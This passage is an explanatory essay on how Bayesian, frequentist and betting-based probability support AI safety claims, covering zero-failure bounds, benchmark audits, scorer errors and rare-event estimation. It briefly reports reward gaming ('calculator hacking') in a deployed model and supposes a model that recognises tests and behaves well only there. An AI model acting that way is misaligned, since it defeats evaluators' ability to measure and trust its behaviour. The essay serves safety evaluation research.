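# Bayesian, Frequentist and Game-Theoretic Probability as Bases for AI Safety Claims

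## Safety claims about AI models and three meanings of probability

A probabilistic safety claim about an AI model is a claim that a specified harmful event is rare when people use the model. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether to accept it. Many are part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some claims are numerical, for example that a model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent in fewer than one use in 1,000. Others are expressed only in words. For example, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the alignment-related risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low".

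Both kinds of claim rest on a notion of probability, and statistics has several. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, which changes as evidence arrives. Frequentist statistics treats probability as a long-run frequency and judges a method by how rarely it errs over many repetitions. Game-theoretic probability, which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out in books of 2001 and 2019, starts from betting. A hypothesis fixes the odds, and money won by betting at those odds is evidence against it.

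### The parts of a safety claim

One example of a safety claim is "this model causes harm X in fewer than one use in 1,000". Harm X is the failure, the specified harmful event that is claimed to be rare. The failure rate is the probability of a failure in one use, for a stated population of uses. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the observed rate depends on the model and on four other things: the procedure testers use to bring out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might misuse the system, and how) and the way testers sample. A change in any of these four can change the observed rate while the model stays the same, so the rate is not a property of the model in the way that a melting point is a property of a metal.

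A person or a program has to decide which outputs count as failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of harm as the probability that a "safety oracle" labels the output harmful. The oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Human experts can also disagree about an output. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress, and agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements.

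Scoring errors matter more as failures get rarer. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and a grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Missed failures are more dangerous for a safety claim than false alarms. If the grader catches only half of all failures, evidence that flagged failures occur in fewer than one use in 1,000 supports only the claim that failures occur in fewer than one use in 500.

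The word "use" also needs a precise definition, because counting users and counting messages can give different rates for the same phenomenon. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that only 0.01% of messages do, a sevenfold difference. Kaur found a similar ambiguity in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model's answers counted as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore know the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, although responses are what users receive.

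The failure rate also depends on the population of uses. The deployment distribution is the mix of situations that arise in real use, as opposed to in tests. A clean test record puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two distributions. Kaur shows this with a case in which the failure occurs only in a kind of situation that the tests almost never contain and that users produce all the time. The gap between tests and ordinary use can be measured. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. That comparison doesn't show how well the test sets match the requests of real attackers, which may matter more for catastrophic harm.

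Even one fixed prompt has a failure rate, because a language model draws its words at random. A claim about that rate should specify the sampling settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt from the same model at two temperatures, and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

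The harm to expect from a given failure rate depends on how much the system is used over a given period. At a million uses a day, a failure rate just under 0.001 allows nearly 1,000 failures daily. Aviation standards specify the period, allowing a safety-critical function such as flight control a failure probability of at most one in a billion per working hour. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) contrast this with the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention, none of which gives a number for acceptable risk. They propose that an authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and that testers only then check a system against them. The order matters because the first step is a value judgement, and testers who set the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the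 system meets.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI make a nearly complete safety claim in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in failures per 100,000 turns of conversation. An automated grader scored the last turn of each conversation. The forecasts covered a subset of ChatGPT traffic that excluded business customers, programmers' use of the API and conversations with attached files. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. Most forecasts for this and two earlier releases were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator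 hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 turns but occurred at a rate of 35.2. This kind of check needs failures frequent enough to count, so it cannot directly confirm a forecast about an event that has never happened.

### Chance and uncertainty about the rate

The last part of the claim is its author's confidence in it, as in "fewer than one use in 1,000, with 95% confidence". The two numbers describe different kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates them with an unfamiliar coin. The result of the next flip depends on chance, so it stays uncertain however often one flips the coin. There is also uncertainty about whether the coin is fair, which comes from ignorance, and a thousand flips would remove most of it. Philosophers call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic.

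An AI model's behavior varies by chance because the model chooses words randomly and users make different requests. The "one in 1,000" describes that chance, while the "95%" describes what the tester knows about it. More testing narrows the range of plausible failure rates but does not change the rate itself. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that people commonly mistake the shrinking error bar on an estimated rate for a fact about randomness in the world, when it concerns only the estimate.

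The line between chance and ignorance is partly a choice. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), it marks where the analyst has decided to stop refining the model. Suppose an AI model fails on almost every request of one unusual type and on no others. To a tester who has not noticed the pattern, the failures seem to occur at random at some low rate. Once the tester notices it, the fault looks nearly deterministic, and the tester is uncertain mainly about how often the unusual request will arrive.

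Using past tests to predict future uses requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information, so tested and future cases are alike. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used it to connect chance with belief. In the version in *It's all in your head* (2026), someone who regards repeated runs of a program as exchangeable, and knows only the chance of a certain output, must expect that output on the next run with a degree of belief equal to that chance. The assumption can easily fail for AI models, because a developer may update the model between the tests and the release, or users may learn to ask for different things.

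### What "95% confident" can mean

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of reaching a confidence statement about the safety of self-driving cars, and remark that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings". Game-theoretic probability adds a third meaning, based on betting.

On the Bayesian reading, the analyst starts with a prior, the probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before considering the evidence, and updates it to a posterior, the probabilities after considering it. The posterior probability of a claim is how strongly to believe it. Of the three readings, only this one allows the statement "the probability that the failure rate is below 0.001 is 95%". The analyst updates the prior using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis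 divided by its probability under another. For example, a run of 3,000 tests without a failure is about 4.5 times as probable if the failure rate is 0.0005 as if it is 0.001, so the run multiplies the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by about 4.5. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes the Bayesian guarantee as coherence, meaning that the probabilities are consistent with one another given the prior and the model, but are only as good as those inputs.

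The frequentist reading needs no prior. It offers coverage, the guarantee that a procedure for computing bounds yields a correct bound in at least a stated share of repetitions. It gives no probability that the particular bound in a safety case is correct, since that bound is either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that, for a test without failures, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, there would have been at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

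Under the betting interpretation, a sceptic tries to make money by betting against the contrary hypothesis, that the model fails in at least one use in 1,000. The sceptic starts with one unit of capital and may place only bets that would be fair or unfavourable to the sceptic if that hypothesis were true. The final capital is an e-value, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. An e-process is a running e-value that stays valid whenever one chooses to stop.

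In *Testing by betting*, Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. Chugg and colleagues caution that a small e-value need not support the hypothesis under test, because a sceptic who bets timidly ends with about as much money as they started with, whatever the truth is. To support a safety claim, the sceptic therefore has to bet against the hypothesis "the model is dangerous", because failing to win money from the hypothesis "the model is safe" would show very little.

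### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a tester decides in advance to test 3,000 uses, drawn at random from the deployment distribution. The tests are independent, the scorer makes no mistakes, and no failure occurs. The tester wants to claim that the failure rate is below 0.001.

If the failure rate is p, the probability of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − p)^3000. The frequentist upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

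1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998.

The claim passes narrowly, since Kaur puts the smallest sufficient number of tests at 2,995. With so small a margin, the form of the confidence statement also matters. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which allots only half of the permitted error to the upper end. At 95% confidence, that interval gives an upper bound of about 0.00123 from the same data, which is too high for the claim.

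A Bayesian might start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After the tests, 95% of the posterior lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/3001), which again rounds to 0.000998. The probability that the failure rate is below 0.001 is now 95.03%, up from 0.1% before the tests.

The sceptic stakes the whole capital on "no failure" at every test. At a failure rate of exactly 0.001, a fair bet on this outcome returns 1/0.999 for each unit staked; at any higher rate the same bet loses money on average. One failure at any point would wipe out the capital. None occurs, and the sceptic finishes with

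(1/0.999)^3000 ≈ 20.1.

That is just above 20, which is 1/0.05. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the hypothesis is true.

The three calculations agree because they all depend on one quantity, 0.999^3000, or about 0.0497, which is the probability of a clean record when the failure rate is exactly at the threshold. The frequentist checks that this number is below 0.05. The sceptic's capital is its reciprocal. The Bayesian, whose uniform prior counts as one extra clean test, subtracts 0.999^3001 from 1. A regulator who reads "95%" in a safety case could therefore be looking at any of the three, and under these ideal conditions would see practically the same number. But each method guarantees something different, and the difference starts to matter as soon as a condition fails.

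Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 0.001, and the developer responds to any failure by discarding the batch and running 3,000 fresh tests, until one batch has no failures. Each batch has about a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean batch in 14 is more than half. The developer then publishes only the clean batch, with its upper bound of 0.000998. That bound is always wrong here because it is below the true rate, and the 5% error rate applied only to a plan of testing one batch. If the 14th batch is the clean one, a Bayesian who includes all 14 will end with a posterior concentrated near 0.001, while one who sees only the last will report 95% belief in a false claim. A sceptic who bets one unit on each batch and counts every bet will have staked 14 units and received 20.1, a return of 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence that the rate is below 0.001.

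Other conditions fail less visibly. Misspecification means that a prior, or an assumed model of how the data arise, does not fit reality. An example is treating 3,000 prompts as independent when a program generated them from a few hundred templates. An adaptive adversary is a person, program or model that chooses its behaviour based on what the evaluator has done, which breaks the link between tests and deployment altogether. The model under test can itself be an adaptive adversary. If it recognises tests and behaves well only there, it will pass all 3,000 whatever its failure rate in real use, and the upper bound, the posterior and the capital of 20.1 will be the same as before.

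## Frequentist coverage and tests without failures

The frequentist bound from 3,000 clean tests is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a tester runs n independent tests with the same unknown failure rate p and sees k failures. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%.

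With k = 0, the calculation for 3,000 clean tests carries over to any n:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the term 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which for large n is about 1 − 3/n, so the upper bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand stated this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for the new endoscopic operations. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

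At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. After a test without failures, the lower bound is always zero. Nazeri and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method because getting a nonzero lower bound on the rate of a rare failure requires an extremely large sample.

### What the 95% refers to

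The 95% applies to the procedure rather than to any single bound. Suppose that 1,000 developers each test a model on 520 randomly drawn prompts, and that each model's true failure rate is 1%. About five developers see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.57%, and about 28 see one failure and report roughly 0.9%. These bounds are wrong because they are below the true rate. The other developers see two or more failures and report correct bounds. Only about 3.4% of the bounds are wrong, which is within the procedure's 5% limit. But if a regulator receives only the five reports with no failures, all the bounds it receives are wrong.

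Coverage does limit the share of bad models that get past that regulator. If the regulator accepts a model only after 2,995 clean tests, at most 5% of the submitted models that fail in at least one use in 1,000 will pass. The share of accepted models that are bad also depends on how many bad models developers submit.

Coverage is easy to confuse with a posterior probability. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply bounds for tests without failures to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. They define confidence as "a lower bound on the probability that the reliability statement is correct". This is true of the procedure before the test, but applying it to a finished test treats coverage as a posterior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*,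 find the frequentist reading "rather contrived", because it refers to experiments that someone could have performed but did not. This objection is weaker when a regulator judges many models by one rule, because the repetitions then actually happen.

### How many tests a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower therefore requires about ten times as many tests.

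| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A model's failure rate also has to be well below the claimed threshold for the model to have a good chance of passing. With the 95% sample sizes in the table, a model with half the threshold failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. A tester can allow for one failure by planning about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p. The tester has to decide this before testing starts, because the test no longer has a 5% error rate if the tester extends it after a failure or stops when the results look good.

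### The aviation precedent

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini examined aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is less extreme than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to last three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours. Software that has run for a billion hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another billion. Butler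 and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long NASA would wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. The expected wait is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that budgets rarely allow more than 10.

The difficulty remains when testers find and fix faults. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to failure rose about 3.7-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs a long run without failures after the last repair. A developer who retrains an AI model after a failure faces much the same problem.

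The 1985 aviation software standard, DO-178A, set no numerical limit on software errors because no trusted method of estimating them was available. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certification then rested on good practice and documentation, which gave far less assurance than was needed. British nuclear guidelines instead barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to add separate protection.

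Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) found that their earlier message was still valid and that requirements had become tougher. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed numerical limit, although others had cited them for figures such as 10⁻⁴. They argued that what can be demonstrated depends on the system and the available evidence.

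They also reported that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the test harness and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. AI evaluation is closer to this situation than to the original one, because copies of a language model can answer prompts in parallel, so running three million tests takes money rather than centuries.

### An audit of AI evaluation suites

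Public test suites are far smaller than that. Kaur audited eight, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Passing every item in the largest suite gives 0.14%, or one in 701.

Kaur also calculated the probability of false certification, the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes a suite without a single failure. For AdvBench, it is 0.5% at a true failure rate of 0.01, 59.4% at 0.001 and 94.9% at 0.0001. For the largest suite, it is 12.2% at 0.001, still above the 5% standard. Seven of the eight suites meet that standard at 0.01. A clean result on these suites can therefore be good evidence against common failures, but it is almost no evidence against rare ones.

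These figures describe sample sizes, and Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them. Two of the suites do not count harmful answers in the ordinary sense. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, consists of multiple-choice questions. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate.

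A reader can compute a bound only if the developer publishes the number of failures and the number of tests. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers exactly. None of the nine disclosures gave the correlation between prompts.

More recent reporting is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives usable counts in places. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful cyber queries and failed every time, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on its success rate for queries of that kind. The child safety table, however, gives Fable 5.1 a harmless-response rate of 99.90% ± 0.15%, a range that extends above 100%, and lists an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, at "100%" with no margin. Both entries are what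 one would expect from the usual normal approximation, which works badly near zero failures and gives a margin of exactly zero when there are none. A bare "100%" could come from 300 tests, which would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, or from 30,000, which would give 0.01%.

### Prompts from shared templates

The bound assumes independent tests. Many suites violate this assumption by drawing prompts in groups that share a template, because a model that fails on one prompt in a group is more likely to fail on the others. The bound still holds if some prompts are harder than others, as long as the tester draws each one independently from the whole population.

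Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance under simple random sampling. For groups of m prompts it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

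Suppose the 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 prompts each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, the effective sample size is 882, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Real correlations can be larger. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when chatbots name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

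An effective sample size is an approximation, and *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) warns against treating it as an exact replacement for the sample size in a coverage guarantee. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. In the example with 120 templates, the upper bound under this model is about 0.20%. A tester who would rather assume nothing about the correlation can safely count each template as a single test. With 120 independently drawn templates and no failures, the bound is then 2.5%.

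The choice matters because a test without failures gives no information about how failures cluster. The tester has to take ρ from somewhere else, perhaps from milder and more frequent failures, and that value may not apply to the failures in question. For example, *The Exceedance Design Effect* describes a set of 1,000 observations that was equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

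More tests help only if they come from new templates. Adding prompts to the same 120 templates cannot raise the effective sample size above 120/0.1, or 1,200, which is too few for a claim of one in 1,000. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the corresponding ceiling for a single group, 1/ρ. The same study found almost no clustering in data from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, because visitors rarely reuse a prompt. Clustering thus comes mostly from how testers build their suites. Anthropic's new test for influence operations, for instance, has 160 conversations but only 16 scenarios. Kaur applies the same reasoning to human attackers, counting an expert's hundred attempts as one trial if the expert adapts each attempt to the last answer.

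### A test population unlike real use

More tests do not correct for a test population that differs from real use. If 2% of real requests are in languages the tests omit, and the model fails on 5% of those, the failure rate in real use is at least 0.001. Three million clean tests in the other languages would give an upper bound of one in a million, a thousand times too low, and further clean tests would make the bound look more precise.

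A tester who knows what share of real use the tests omit can still bound the overall failure rate. If the tests match the rest of real use perfectly, that rate is at most the bound from the tests plus the omitted share. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses, the tester must therefore show that the omitted share is below one in 1,000, or have separate evidence about how the model behaves in the omitted uses.

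Littlewood and Strigini reported the same difficulty with ordinary software, whose reliability could differ greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. For AI models, Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare the tests with, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

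### A scorer that misses failures

If a scorer catches only a share t of the failures, the tester must divide the upper bound by t. With t = 0.5, a claim of one in 1,000 needs about 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. More tests therefore help if the tester knows t and the misses are spread evenly. If the scorer never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

Estimating t requires real failures that humans have labelled. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, human annotators checked 500 labels from an AI judge. The judge had passed 3 of the 186 responses that the humans considered unsafe. The paper gives the false negative rate as 3/500, but the relevant rate is 3/186, or 1.6%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4%. That would be a small correction, but it applies only to the failures in that sample. A judge might do much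 worse on rare and technical failures, such as subtly usable advice on nerve agents.

The rule of three also applies to the judge that flags failures. If the judge catches all 59 known failures in a random sample of the relevant kind, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such failures. Combined with a 95% bound on the flagged rate, this supports a conclusion with at least 90% confidence, because each bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time.

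False alarms cause a different problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a certification test that uses a small set of human labels to measure an AI judge's errors, and then applies the judge to a much larger set. If the judge flags a share f of the harmless outputs and a share t of the failures, a true failure rate of α produces a flagged rate of

f + (t − f)α.

The test lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty about f and t, then compares the observed flagged rate with it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same relationship in reverse to correct an estimated rate.

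The method can save much human work when failures are common, and Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a tolerated failure rate of 25%. It works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose a judge has f = 1% and t = 90%, and the threshold is one failure in 1,000. The judge flags 1.089% of outputs from a model exactly at the threshold and 1% from a model that never fails. By their formula, the tester needs about 34,000 human-labelled harmless outputs to estimate f precisely enough to tell these models apart even half of the time, however many outputs the judge scores. That is more than ten times the 2,995 labels needed for a direct test with human scorers. It takes less work for humans to review every flagged output, about 30 in a batch of 3,000, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the misses to estimate.

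### The case for coverage

The main argument for coverage is that it needs no prior. Two analysts with the same test plan and the same counts will compute the same bound, and a developer's optimism about the model cannot improve that bound. This is an advantage for failures far rarer than the tests can reveal. Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer Bayesian methods, give the example of an observer who wants to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing, that the median time to failure is a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must believe almost exactly that before testing begins.

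A tester can also check the error rate using a failure that is common enough to measure, such as one that occurs in 2% of 100,000 logged answers. The tester repeatedly draws samples of 520 answers from the log, the same way the real test draws its prompts, and computes a bound from each sample. If more than 5% of the bounds fall below 2%, the procedure does not have its stated coverage. This check would quickly expose a template problem, but it cannot show that failures too rare to appear in the log behave the same way.

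Bayesian critics object to how people use these bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, which analysts often choose to be conservative, can backfire in later predictions and decisions. Suppose a tester scores the same 3,000 answers for 20 kinds of harm and finds none. The upper bound for each harm is 0.1%, so the 20 bounds add up to 2%. But the upper bound on the chance that an answer contains at least one of the harms is also 0.1%, because none of the 3,000 answers did. An upper bound is suited to deciding whether a model meets a threshold, but it is a poor substitute for an estimate of expected harm.

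A coverage claim is about repetitions, so it is meaningless until the person making it names the population and says what would be repeated. This means specifying where the prompts come from, what counts as one test and how the scorer works. Kaur's proposed template for reporting a clean result has fields for most of these details, including the number of answers per prompt and the correlation between prompts. Developers already have nearly all of this information when they finish an evaluation.

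## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

After n tests without a failure, the frequentist upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because each test yields only a pass or a fail. A language model provides more information, because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the exact probability of that answer to that prompt, so a developer who sees a harmful answer once can calculate how likely it is. Several methods use this kind of internal information to study failure rates far below 1/n, but each either relies on an assumption where the tests have no data or proves less than a safety claim needs.

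Most of these estimates start from the failure rate on a single prompt. The failure rate over a population of uses is the average of these single-prompt rates over the prompts users send.

Per-prompt failure rates are often low but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safety training). For each request, they first took one answer by choosing the likeliest token at every step, then drew 10,000 random answers.

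| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high because an automated judge labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

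### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute and still misses most failures rarer than one in 10,000. Importance sampling draws the answers from a second model that fails more often and corrects for the difference between the two models.

Write p(x) for the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) for the probability that the sampling model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the sampling model, the tester estimates the original model's failure rate as

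(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under the sampling model turns up 1,000 times too often, so it counts for only a thousandth. The expected value of each term in the sum is

Σₓ q(x) h(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σₓ h(x) p(x),

which is the original model's failure rate. Because q cancels, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true rate. This holds for any sampling model that can produce every failure the original can.

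Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the sampling model once in 10. Among 500 answers from the sampling model, about 50 are failures. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the weighted total is 0.05 and the estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues made their sampling models by altering the original models so that they gave harmful answers more readily. The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for failure rates near one in 10,000. But the comparison included only prompts for which direct sampling had found a failure, so it supports the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000. For one prompt, the method estimated Phi-4's failure rate at 5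 × 10⁻¹². Checking that estimate directly would take hundreds of billions of answers.

At such low rates, the estimate depends on whether the sampling model produces every kind of failure often enough. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in plain English once in 100,000 answers and hides it in code once in 10,000. The sampling model gives the English advice half the time, but the code only once in 10 million answers. A tester who draws 1,000 answers will see about 500 failures, all in English. The tester will estimate the failure rate at 0.00001, with a standard error of about 3%, although the true rate is 0.00011, eleven times higher.

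That estimate is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate on average. In about one test in 10,000, a code answer turns up, counts as 1,000 failures and pushes the estimate to about 1. But a tester who runs the test only once will most likely get an underestimate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced this kind of error. The researchers tuned two methods of this type, including Angell and colleagues', to estimate how often a small story-writing model wrote something highly toxic. Both estimates were within 8% of a reference value from direct sampling. The researchers then lowered the toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted as failures, and reused the same samples. The reference rate rose from 0.000044 to 0.00029, leaving both estimates about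 60% too low. A safety team could make the same mistake by widening its definition of a harm after testing.

Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates text only with the original model. At intervals, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some answers in the groups more likely to fail and drops some in the crowded groups. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure, and it is unbiased for any choice of groups. After the change of threshold, three of the four versions tested gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value.

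Single runs were still noisy. On another prompt, with a failure rate of about 0.000012, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.000020 across 40 runs of 14,336 answers each. Plain sampling with that budget would have had a standard deviation of about 0.000029, and Angell and colleagues' method, as Liu and colleagues ran it, had one of 0.000037. The tenfold saving therefore cannot be expected on every task.

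Importance sampling produces an estimate without a coverage guarantee. Drawing half of the n answers from the original model gives a guarantee, but a weaker one than the rule of three. If the tester knows nothing about what the sampling model misses, only the answers from the original model can reveal those failures. If that half contains no failures, the 95% bound on the missed ones is 3/(n/2), or 6/n, compared with 3/n when all n answers come from the original model. To get below 1/n, the tester has to assume that the sampling model misses nothing important.

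### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Even an accurate failure rate for one prompt may not hold for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each. Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² on a prompt that asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. On the most harmful rewording of that prompt, the estimate was 0.0015, or 300 million times higher.

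A developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst prompts in deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this from a much smaller test set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the failure rate p of every prompt in the test set.
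2. Convert each rate into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test prompts score at least that high. With 1,000 prompts, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × score + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a failure rate. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

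The theory supports using a straight line because the upper tails of many distributions approach this shape. Along the line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, so that −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 4.1, which is a failure rate of 1.7% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000.

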